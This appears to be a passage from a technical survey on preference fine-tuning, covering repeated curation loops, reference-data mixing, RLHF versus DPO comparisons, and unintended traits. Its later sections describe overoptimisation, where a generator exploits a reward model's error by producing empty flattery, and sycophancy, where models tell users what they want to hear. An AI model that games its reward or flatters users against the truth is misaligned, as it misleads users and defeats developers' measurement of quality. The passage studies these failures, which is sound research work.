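A preference that is barely visible in a single round can shape the final model. If two classes start out equally common and one has a weight 10% higher, the ratio between them becomes $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ to 1 after ten rounds with many candidates, and 6.7 to 1 after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues note that the people who rated one public dataset of generated images were mostly Western and well educated, and that a similar bias probably affects other images that users select online.

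Individual images don't seem to have become worse. Precision, which estimates how many generated images look like real ones, increased in all the CIFAR-10 experiments. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the whole distribution of generated images with that of real ones, became much worse when the model trained only on selected images. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal class proportions. A developer who looks only at individual samples could miss the problem.

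### Mixing in reference data

The usual remedy is to add some fixed data to every round. These can be real examples or outputs from the original model. If a share $\eta$ of the training data comes from selection and the rest from a reference distribution, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta\,p_t(y)\,H(y).$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, starting from the reference distribution, the average weight after every round is higher than at the start by at least

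$$\eta(1-\eta)^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

They also prove that the model stays near the reference distribution if $\eta$ is below $1/K$. If an output is at most $m$ times as common as in the reference data, then after the next round it is at most $(1-\eta) + \eta K m$ times as common. Solving for the value of $m$ that no longer grows gives a limit on the KL divergence:

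$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}$$

When a quarter of the data comes from selection between two candidates, the divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats. With four candidates, a quarter is too large a share for the theorem to apply.

Larger shares of selected data can work in practice. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with selected outputs making up a third of the data, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Earlier work had shown that loops that add the model's own outputs without selecting them are stable if less than a third of the data is generated. A further theorem by Ferbach and colleagues extends this to any share, as long as the best model the network can represent is close enough to the real data.

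Stability costs reward. For a very large number of candidates and unchanging preferences, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive the distribution at which the loop settles:

$$p(y) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - \eta\,e^{r(y)}/Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the average weight under $p$ itself, so a developer has to solve for it numerically. The table shows the rounded results for the three answers when the reference data comes from the reference model.

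| Share from selection | A | B | C | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 2.58 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.38 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The reference data preserve bad outputs as well as good ones. At 80%, the wrong answer, C, is more common than the rambling but correct answer, B, because every round adds C back. Stopping early gives a better result here, since six rounds of pairwise selection without reference data bring A to 77%, with B at 20% and C at 3%. However, mixing in reference data means the developer doesn't need to know when to stop, and it makes more sense if those data are examples that people have checked rather than the model's first attempts.

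### Selecting by more than one preference

Using two different rewards may also keep some variety, even without reference data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which each choice uses one of two rewards, picked at random, with the first used for a share $q$ of the choices. If each reward has its own region of best outputs, and everything outside those regions loses probability in every round, the model converges on the two regions. The first region's share is closer to $q$ when each reward favours the other's region less.

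In the earlier coffee example, one round of pairwise selection left lukewarm coffee at a third of the output. Suppose that the hot-coffee drinker makes 60% of the choices, and that each drinker gives a weight of 4 to their favourite, 2 to lukewarm coffee and 1 to the opposite extreme. With many candidates per choice, repeated selection removes the lukewarm coffee, and the model ends up serving two thirds hot and one third iced. But if both drinkers raise the weight of lukewarm coffee from 2 to 3, the model ends up serving only lukewarm coffee. Repetition can therefore preserve a disagreement or replace it with a compromise, depending on how much people like the compromise. Falahati and colleagues saw the same switch on artificial data as they moved the two preferred regions closer together.

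The CIFAR-10 experiments measured variety by the entropy of the class proportions, which is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common and zero when only one remains. Retraining with a single preferred class gave an entropy of 0.03. Preferring two classes equally often gave 1.10, and preferring five gave 1.69. FID also improved, from 100.0 with one preferred class to 77.6 with two and 35.9 with five.

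Minority preferences had much less protection than the theory suggests. When 30% of the choices followed one preference and 70% followed the other, the entropy was only 0.04. A model that generated the two preferred classes in those proportions would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority's class had almost disappeared. The theorem assumes exact retraining and many candidates, and the experiment had neither.

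### When preferences follow the model

All these results assume that people's preferences stay the same while the model changes. Wei and colleagues drop this assumption, citing experiments in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant changed their opinions on the topic.

In this model of user preferences, each output has a list of features, such as a classifier's probabilities for each class, and a list of numbers $w$ describes which features users currently like. The reward is how well the two lists match, multiplied by a number $\tau$ that sets how strongly preferences affect choices. After each round, $w$ moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the average features of the retrained model's outputs.

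Without reference data, any output can become a stable end state if no other output has the same features. The model then generates only that output, and users have come to prefer it. Fixed preferences always lead to the best outputs, but when preferences change, the result can depend on where the loop started, because an output that becomes common also becomes more popular. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

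The theorem guarantees lock-in only close to such an end state. For outputs with completely unrelated features, the guarantee requires that one output already make up more than 87.5% of what the model generates and that users already strongly prefer it. Experiments are therefore needed to show what happens from an even start.

With enough reference data, the loop has a unique end state, which it reaches from any start. The proof shows that each round brings any two versions of the model and its users closer together, provided that

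$$\eta\left(2e^{2\tau}\big(2+e^{2\tau}\big) + 4\tau e^{4\tau}\right) < 1.$$

At $\tau = 5$, the value used in most of the experiments, this condition limits selected outputs to about one part in ten billion of the training data. Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case values and test much larger shares of selected outputs.

One experiment ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, starting from a model that generated the ten classes about equally often. Without reference data, the model's output became more than 95% aeroplanes when users initially liked aeroplanes, and mostly cats when they initially liked cats. When 90% of each training batch was real photographs, the proportions stayed close to equal in both cases. When half the data came from selection, aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%. The formula for unchanging preferences predicts about 55%, so it is fairly accurate for a real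 image generator.

However, the experiments provide better evidence about reference data than about changing preferences. In the main tests, $w$ moved only 1% of the way per round, so after 20 rounds it was still mostly the original preference. At that speed, two groups with different tastes would need hundreds of rounds to converge. The formula predicts that, with 90% real photographs, each group's favourite class (aeroplanes for one, cats for the other) would settle at about 19% while tastes stay the same. The two runs looked alike mainly because both were close to the real data. When Wei and colleagues let preferences move 30% of the way per round, the preferences first became less specific, which slowed the concentration, but the aeroplanes then made them more specific again.

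The loop behaved similarly on text. GPT-2 generated news items on four topics from the AG News dataset. With users who started out preferring sport, the share of sports items exceeded 90% after ten rounds without reference data. Reference data again limited this concentration, although the results fluctuated more. Even when GPT-2 trained only on an equal mixture of topics, it didn't generate the topics equally often.

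Wei and colleagues also choose the reference data to protect particular classes at the lowest cost, using a rule that follows from the update formula. If a third of each batch is reference data and frogs must make up at least 8% of the output, frogs should make up 24% of the reference data, so that they reach 8% of the batch even if selection removes all frogs from the rest. On CIFAR-10, all four protected classes stayed above 8% when 67% of the data came from selection. Reference data with equal class proportions failed to achieve this even when only 50% came from selection. On AG News, the protected topic reached 14%, just short of its 15% target, and the reference data cost more than with equal proportions.

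The loop becomes harder to predict when several models share data, since each may train on outputs that another model's users selected. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that this interaction can amplify, weaken or even reverse the effect of selection.

### Choosing the settings

Two to four candidates per choice are a sensible start when people do the selecting. People can compare that many quickly, and the model changes slowly enough for the developer to notice problems between rounds. With an automatic scorer, ten candidates may be enough. In Wei and colleagues' image experiments, ten gave almost the same results as an unlimited number, while with two the outputs concentrated more slowly. However, each extra round requires another retraining, which adds errors. When Wei and colleagues replaced the flow matching model with a diffusion model, its images became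 blurrier over ten rounds, most of all without reference data.

The number of rounds takes the place of $1/\beta$, but the developer doesn't have to choose it in advance. After each round, a judge who took no part in the selection can compare the new model with the previous one. The gains should shrink as the candidates become more alike, since the guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance. This is a reason to use later comparisons on prompts where the model's outputs still differ in quality.

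If a developer needs to preserve particular kinds of output, the frog calculation gives the amount of reference data required. Otherwise, they can start with a training set that is half reference data and compare the result with a short run that uses none. The reference data should be good enough to imitate, because the model will keep reproducing it.

Each round needs new outputs from the latest model and new judgements of them. Retraining on the old preferred outputs only moves the model closer to the distribution of those outputs. A reward model can supply the new judgements with little effort, but people should regularly judge some of the new pairs too, because the outputs move away from those the reward model was fitted on. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* reports that reusing one flow on film reviews worked better than training a new one each round, but it gives no figures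 for training a new one.

To decide when to stop, a developer needs to measure variety both between kinds of output and within each kind. The entropy of topics or image classes shows whether whole categories are disappearing, but not whether all the remaining aeroplanes look the same. Falahati and colleagues therefore also measured how much image features varied within each class. This variation was 0.05 after retraining with one preference and 0.85 with five.

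Reward variance is a poor warning sign. In the example, it rises for the first two rounds, while the wrong answer is losing its lead, and only later falls. A drop in overall variety can be a false alarm, because some of the loss is just bad outputs disappearing. A better approach is to measure variety among outputs that pass a basic quality check, and to stop when it starts to fall faster than the independent judge's ratings improve. The developer should save the model from every round, because selection alone can't bring back an output that has disappeared.

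## Comparing the result with RLHF and DPO

Few of the experiments described so far isolate the effect of the training method, because the methods often differed in how much data they had or how much of the model they could update. In a fair comparison, every method starts from the same model with the same preference pairs and gets the same total compute. Compute needs to be matched because RLHF uses much of it to sample and score new outputs, while positive-only fine-tuning on an existing dataset does neither. The comparison should also count all the human judgements behind each result, including those behind any downloaded reward model. The judge should have had no part in labelling or selecting the training data.

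Win rates are also hard to interpret without the KL divergence from the reference model. Most of these methods achieve higher win rates if the developer trains for longer or lowers $\beta$, at least up to a point, so a difference in win rate between models at different KL divergences partly reflects those choices. Developers can account for this by training each method with several training lengths or values of $\beta$ and comparing the results at equal KL, as in the J-BOND experiments.

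### The same labels, with and without fresh samples

In theory, RLHF and DPO should give the same result. Both fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same pairs by maximum likelihood. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same generator, for any number of pairs, if the reward model can represent the same set of rewards that a generator can express through its likelihood ratios. The proof also assumes exact optimisation and a network flexible enough to represent the optimum.

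Fresh samples shouldn't add any information about what people prefer, either. The reward model that labels them was trained on the original pairs, so its labels can't contain human judgements that the pairs lacked.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about SPIN, a method that treats human-written demonstrations as winners and the model's own samples as losers. With a linear loss, the average SPIN update is the same as in plain fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The losers have no effect because a model's probabilities always sum to one:

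$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

They then tested RLHF's advantage in a controlled experiment on summarising Reddit posts, using Pythia language models and pairs of summaries that people had judged. They used the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between optimisers. The offline version trained directly on the judged pairs. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint as the generator. The generator then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. Both versions took the same number of training steps with the same settings.

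The online version won more often across three training runs, with GPT-4o as the judge. An online round also improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, without any new human labels. To check that the gain wasn't specific to GPT-4o's judgments, Swamy and colleagues computed an objective that combines the model's fit to the preference data with its KL divergence from the reference model, and found that the extra round improved this objective too.

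This comparison is fairer than most because both versions used the same starting model, human labels and number of training steps, and the judge hadn't labelled the data. The online version used more sampling compute, though, because it needed 25 summaries per post. Both versions also learned from rejected summaries, so the result applies only indirectly to fine-tuning on preferred outputs alone.

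### What could explain the gap

If fresh samples contain no new information about preferences, they must be useful for some other reason. Extra pairs might make optimisation easier even when they are redundant, as a few more filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online round, but the win rate barely changed. Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than generators from varied data. However, the online round still improved the offline DPO model when they replaced the human dataset with pairs from a single model and had GPT-4o choose the winners.

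Another explanation is that DPO only weakly constrains the generator to stay close to the reference model. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities. If both fall to a hundredth of what they were, the loss on the pair stays the same, and the freed probability can go to outputs that appear in no pair. RLHF samples from the generator during training, so its KL penalty applies to whatever the generator now produces. Positive-only fine-tuning also avoids this weakness, because its loss rises when the winner becomes less likely. Swamy and colleagues accept that DPO's weak constraint contributes, but their two versions used the same kind of regularisation and still differed. They also note that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap in other experiments.

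The best-supported explanation is that the two kinds of reward generalise differently. A reward model gives one score to a complete answer, while a generator's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The whole-answer scorer was the most accurate on held-out pairs. A token-by-token scorer was less accurate, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves the reference model, was the least accurate. The order was the same when they used each scorer to choose the best of $N$ new summaries and increased $N$.

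Their proposed reason is that recognising a good answer can be easier to learn than writing one. In their example of a maze, a network can learn the reward from some examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are preferred to routes that don't. To learn to navigate directly, it needs data that determine the best direction in every cell. If a simple rule explains the preferences, a reward model tends to learn it, and reinforcement learning then only has to search generators that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches all generators, including those whose implicit reward fits the preference pairs in some complicated way.

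For summaries, reward models much smaller than the generator selected almost equally good outputs, and larger reward models did no better. This suggests the preference is easy to learn, though it doesn't measure how much harder writing the summaries is to learn. If the explanation is right, RLHF's advantage should shrink on tasks where writing a good answer is about as easy as recognising one.

A reward model may help even when there are no comparisons to learn from. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with only demonstrations. They alternate between training the generator to earn a high reward and adjusting the reward so that it scores the demonstrations above the generator's own outputs. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and chat with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, their method compared favourably with plain fine-tuning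 and SPIN. So a developer who has only preferred outputs can either train the generator to copy them or infer a reward from them.

### When fresh samples help and when they hurt

One round of pairwise selection can at most double an output's probability, so the developer needs fresh samples to raise it further. These samples matter most when the best outputs are rare at the start.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found this pattern using artificial rewards. One task rewarded shorter answers, which were uncommon in the model's normal output. Another gave the highest reward to answers close to the average length of 203. They varied how many outputs the model generated before they sampled again from its updated version. More frequent sampling made learning faster and better on the short-answer task but made little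 difference on the average-length task. The advantage was largest when they also skewed the preference data by cutting 95% of the responses to a much shorter length.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested whether a developer could save compute by training several times on each batch of samples. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, which they attribute to its mechanism for ignoring samples that the current model has moved too far away from. Training on the best of $N$ samples improved with a second update per batch but got worse with too many. Its loss has no such mechanism, so it keeps pulling the model back toward the older version that generated the samples. They concluded that plain training on preferred outputs can be enough when good outputs are already common under the reference model.

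In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that on-policy data sometimes made DPO worse. They trained three language models with DPO, either on existing answers from the UltraFeedback dataset or on the model's own (on-policy) samples. PairRM, an existing preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

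| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Existing answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Existing answers, twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Existing answers, then own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own samples than from the existing answers, and it reached 44.5% after two rounds of training on its own samples. Zephyr gained more from the existing answers at first, but after one round of training on those, it gained more from its own samples. Phi-2 did worse after training on its own samples than before, but its scores are so low that differences of one or two points mean little.

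Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, "preference injection", the model needs varied examples that show what the judge prefers. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", it benefits more from high-quality candidates, which by then it can produce itself. They also propose a test for when to switch, based on whether the existing answers or the model's own outputs better approximate the text that the judge prefers.

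These results show that on-policy data isn't always better. They are more consistent with the limits on selection, since comparing two poor answers can't show a model what a much better one looks like. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples. UltraFeedback contains answers from many strong models, so the existing data was often better than anything Zephyr or Phi-2 could write. PairRM also provided new judgments of the new samples, whereas the reward model in Swamy and colleagues' experiment could only extrapolate from the old ones. Nor did the experiment test the explanation that checking an answer is easier than writing one, because neither version had to learn a separate reward model.

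For a developer, the two sets of findings are compatible. A weak model should first learn from good existing outputs, by DPO or by positive-only fine-tuning. Once its own samples include answers of similar quality, a scorer can select them, and fresh samples become worth generating.

### A target language model in place of a reward

Most of these comparisons measure success by reward or win rate. *Beyond RLHF* instead compares methods by how close each comes to the ideal language model $\pi^*$ that it assumes underlies annotators' choices. It takes the probability of preferring an output $y$ to be proportional to $\pi^*(y)^\gamma$ and derives three training objectives, each related to an existing method.

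1. Preference maximum likelihood estimation (PMLE) resembles DPO. It minimises $-\log \sigma\big(\gamma \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}\big)$ and adds a separate penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO puts the reference model inside the logistic function, whereas this penalty uses the model's own samples and so restores the missing tether.
2. Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then replaces each recorded verdict with the reward model's predicted probability. If A won its only comparison with B but the reward model gives A a 73% chance, the generator trains toward 73%, so a single verdict no longer pushes the likelihood ratio to infinity.
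3. Reverse-KL minimisation resembles RLHF. It maximises expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the entropy of the generator, minus the usual KL penalty.

The entropy term resolves the problem that RLHF collapses onto one answer as $\beta$ goes to zero. With it, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\gamma)},$$

which approaches $e^{r(y)/\gamma}$, the assumed target, as $\beta$ shrinks. In the three-answer example with $\gamma = 1$, it approaches 57% A, 29% B and 14% C, while RLHF would approach 100% A. The earlier objection about gibberish still applies, so in practice the penalty toward the reference model has to stay.

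For all three objectives, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the forward KL from the target to the trained model is at most of order $1/n$ for $n$ preference pairs, so doubling the data halves the bound. For PMLE, and for distillation on the same responses, the bound is

$$\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

and for reverse-KL minimisation it is

$$\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{C_R}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|R|/\delta)}{n}.$$

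Here $|\Pi|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of generators and reward models that training can choose from, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficients $C_\Pi$ and $C_R$ measure how well the annotated outputs represent those of the ideal model. They are large when the annotated outputs almost never resemble what the ideal model would write, because even large errors on the ideal model's outputs are then hard to detect from the data.

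The bounds differ because PMLE must learn the whole generator from the annotated outputs, so poor coverage multiplies the generator's complexity. Reverse-KL minimisation uses those outputs only to fit the reward model, so poor coverage multiplies only the reward model's complexity. Ignoring $\delta$, suppose that $\gamma = 1$, $\ln|\Pi| = 1{,}000$, $\ln|R| = 100$, $C_\Pi = 20$ and $C_R = 10$. The PMLE bound is then $20{,}000/n$ and the reverse-KL bound is $2{,}000/n$.

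The paper overstates this result by presenting it as theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. Both results are upper bounds on the error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. The hidden constants can also grow exponentially with the largest allowed difference in log-probability, which may be enormous for whole texts. Most importantly, the advantage depends on reward models being simpler than generators. If both are chosen from equally large sets with equal coverage, as in the idealised setting of Swamy and colleagues, the reverse-KL bound is no longer smaller. The theorem therefore makes the argument about easy checking precise but doesn't provide independent evidence for it.

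The summarisation experiments compared each objective with the most similar existing method, which for preference distillation was REBEL. REBEL trains the generator so that its likelihood ratios match differences in reward. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table gives win rates in percent and KL from the reference model in nats, averaged over three runs.

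| Method | Win rate, Pythia-2.8B | KL, 2.8B | Win rate, Pythia-6.9B | KL, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 64 | 55.6 | 54 |
| PMLE | 49.1 | 31 | 59.0 | 24 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 26 | 82.5 | 30 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 28 | 83.9 | 29 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 25 | 82.0 | 24 |
| Reverse-KL minimisation | 73.0 | 26 | 84.0 | 24 |

On the larger model, PMLE and RLHF ended at almost the same KL divergence from the reference model, but RLHF won 82% of its comparisons and PMLE won 59%. RLHF's lead therefore can't come from moving further from the reference model. DPO moved more than twice as far as RLHF and won least often. The new objectives beat related methods by only one to three percentage points, and with 600 posts the standard error of a single win rate is about two points.

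The large gap in the table is between methods that use a reward model and those that don't. Preference distillation did as well as RLHF without reinforcement learning, even though its bound on the same responses is no better than PMLE's. This fits the finding that whole-answer scorers generalise better, and suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without a policy gradient.

All these distances are large. If a scorer picked the best of $n$ samples, a KL of 25 nats would correspond to $n$ of about 200 billion, and the chosen output would almost always score higher than the reference model's output. In trained models, most of such a distance probably comes from changes in wording and style that do little to raise the win rate.

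The chat experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used prompts from UltraFeedback. PMLE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.6% to 53.2%, while DPO reached 44.7%, REBEL 52.0% and preference distillation 54.5%. On Arena Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, PMLE scored 46.5%, DPO 45.1%, distillation 41.9% and REBEL 39.8%. The chat comparison doesn't include RLHF or reverse-KL minimisation, so it can't test the theory's main prediction, but it does show that the advantage of using a reward model depends on the task and the judge.

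### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The main drawback of reward models is that a generator can exploit their mistakes. Suppose that, in the three-answer example, the reference model also produces a fourth answer, D, 1% of the time, which reduces the share of the wrong answer C to 49%. D is a page of empty flattery. It is as bad as C and should have a weight of 1, but the reward model was never trained on a comparison that included it and gives it a weight of 20. The table shows the tilted distribution for different values of $\beta$.

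| $\beta$ | Share of D | Average weight, as scored | Average weight, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 2.1 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 3% | 2.8 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 10% | 4.3 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10.8 | 2.21 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 19.4 | 1.10 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while true quality improves at first and then falls below its starting point, a pattern called overoptimisation. Swamy and colleagues cite 2023 work on it by Gao and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as a sign that neither reward models nor generators generalise well far from their training data.

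A method without a reward model can still have this problem, because the calculation uses only the reward, wherever it comes from. DPO's likelihood ratios also define a reward, and if that reward is too high for D, the generator produces too much D. The error may even be harder to control, because D appears in few of the pairs and the loss hardly restricts outputs outside them. *Beyond RLHF* cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO can converge to a degenerate distribution. In the paper's experiment with the smaller Pythia model, DPO scored higher than PMLE under the reward model (2.66 against 2.38) but had a slightly lower win rate. The difference in win rates is small, so this is only weak evidence of the same problem.

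Positive-only fine-tuning limits the damage from a flawed scorer by changing the model less. If the scorer always picks output D when it appears among two candidates, D's share rises from 1% to 2%. With 16 candidates it rises to 15%, and further rounds raise it again. Keeping the number of candidates and rounds small limits this damage, but also limits how far good outputs can spread.

Recent work makes the hidden reward visible. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, trained video generators on human preferences and then used the same generators to score videos. They add noise to a video and ask how accurately the trained generator predicts its velocity, compared with a frozen reference model:

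$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{error of reference model on } y - \text{error of trained model on } y\big]$$

A video gets a high score if preference training has made it easier for the generator to predict. As in FlowDPO, the score uses squared error in place of the negative log-likelihood, so it only approximates DPO's implicit reward.

Annotators judged the quality of the motion in 84,597 pairs of videos from ten generators. On 4,800 held-out pairs, the score from a 14-billion-parameter generator agreed with the annotators 89% of the time. A separate reward head on the same generator's features reached 83%, and a reward model built on a vision-language model reached 78%. All three figures may be too high. The pairs came from only 48,757 videos, each appearing in between three and four pairs on average, so random splitting probably left many held-out videos in the training data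 too.

Fu and colleagues also describe a version for positive-only fine-tuning that omits the reference model and scores each video only by the trained generator's error. In the three-answer example, such a score would rank the wrong answer first, because that answer is the most common winner. A generator trained only on winners still contains a usable reward, but extracting it requires dividing the generator's probabilities by the reference model's.

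When Fu and colleagues used their score to train a smaller generator further, training collapsed within about 250 steps. Normalising the scores among videos for the same prompt prevented this, and the generator then improved on several automatic measures. They attribute the collapse to scores that varied too much in scale between prompts and noise levels. The collapse is therefore evidence that an implicit reward needs careful handling, but not necessarily a case of overoptimisation.

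A clearer case comes from Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*. Their method takes a small image generator before and after reward training and uses the difference between the two to steer a larger, frozen generator:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{large}} + w\,\big(v_{\text{small, trained}} - v_{\text{small, original}}\big)$$

The strength $w$ corresponds to $1/\beta$. If the large generator were the same as the small original one, $w = 1$ would reproduce the trained version, and $w = 2$ would aim for the tilted distribution at half the trained version's $\beta$. Generating the images requires no reward model. With $w = 2$, the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 0.68 to 0.90, close to the small trained generator's 0.93.

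As Xie and colleagues increased $w$, five of the six quality measures rose and then fell, most of them peaking at strengths between 2 and 4. The sixth, legible text, rose to a plateau. They call the decline over-optimisation. Even measures the small generator had been trained to increase, such as PickScore, fell, so the difference between the two small generators was no longer a good guide to those measures. Some of the decline may also come from pushing the large generator toward images that neither small generator can handle. The small generators were trained with explicit rewards, so the experiment doesn't test preference pairs directly, but it does show that over-optimisation can occur without a reward model at generation time.

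### Wrong scores and wrong preferences

In the flattery example, the annotators would have rejected D if they had seen it. The fault lay in the learned scorer, and more labels could correct it. Other errors come from the preferences themselves. Tajwar and colleagues note that annotators usually favour much longer responses. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are long and half are short, and both are equally good, but people choose the long one in 60% of mixed pairs. Then 55% of the winners are long, while the RLHF and DPO optimum has 60% long answers at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$.

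Even a perfect reward model would fully reproduce the bias in this calculation, and a larger dataset would only make the 60% estimate more precise. One round of positive-only fine-tuning adds less of this bias, but the bias accumulates over repeated rounds because they act like lowering $\beta$.

A developer can tell the two kinds of error apart by collecting outputs that score much higher than before and showing them to the original annotators, and also to fact-checkers, experts or users who have acted on the answers. If the annotators dislike these outputs, the reward model is wrong, and adding their new judgements to its training data should help. If the annotators like them but the others do not, the preferences themselves are the problem, and the developer has to change the instructions, the annotators or the kind of evidence they see. Methods without a reward model need the same check,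 using outputs that have become much more common since training.

### Choosing a method

The evidence doesn't support one choice for every developer. A reward model seems worth training for open-ended text when the starting model is fairly good and there is compute for sampling. There is less evidence about what works with few labels. The summarisation results come from a full dataset, and the best example with very little data is Flow to Better, which used 15 comparisons of robot recordings. The table gives a starting point for each situation and lists what to check before relying on it.

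| Situation | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Closed text model | A separate rewriter, or best-of-$n$ if several samples per answer are affordable | Cost per answer, and whether the rewriter changes correct facts |
| Closed image or control model | A flow from dispreferred to preferred outputs | Whether outputs that were already good get worse |
| Few labels | A reward model fitted to them, which then ranks fresh samples | People's verdicts on the outputs it ranks highest |
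| Model much weaker than the available outputs | Positive-only fine-tuning or DPO on those outputs, then fresh samples | Whether the model's own samples have caught up |
| Reliable checker | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then a method that also uses wrong answers | Hard prompts with no correct samples, and falling entropy |
| Continuous outputs, with access to the weights | Mirrored velocity fields if the model made the pairs, positive-only fine-tuning if better models did | Quality measures that did not select the pairs |
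| Need for diversity | One round of positive-only fine-tuning, or several rounds with reference data mixed in | Variety among outputs that pass a basic quality test |

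## Checking for traits that selection did not intend

The verdict on a preference pair carries at most one bit of information, which answer won, but positive-only fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole winning answer. The model therefore also learns any reasoning that comes before the conclusion, and habits that played no part in the verdict, such as the opening compliments described earlier.

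Other traits become more common because they tend to accompany the feature that annotators chose. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct, and annotators comparing two answers always pick a correct one over a wrong one. Three quarters of the winners are then correct. If 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones sound confident, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 55%, although nobody was selecting for confidence.

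Unintended traits can come from judges who reward a fault, from the model that wrote the samples, or from the instructions it followed. A developer needs to know which, because better judges can't remove a trait that all the samples share.

### Faults that judges reward

The best-studied fault of this kind is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance by more than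 about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. Each flattering answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples that agreed with the user, chosen with another reward model to make it persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model scored these answers above brief corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and couldn't check the facts, so collecting more labels of the same kind may not help much.

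Selection passes this weakness on. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge chose. Some kinds of sycophancy also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

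Later work qualifies the picture of what people prefer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with users is not a fault when they are right. They graded 41,783 examples from three datasets for how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

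| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

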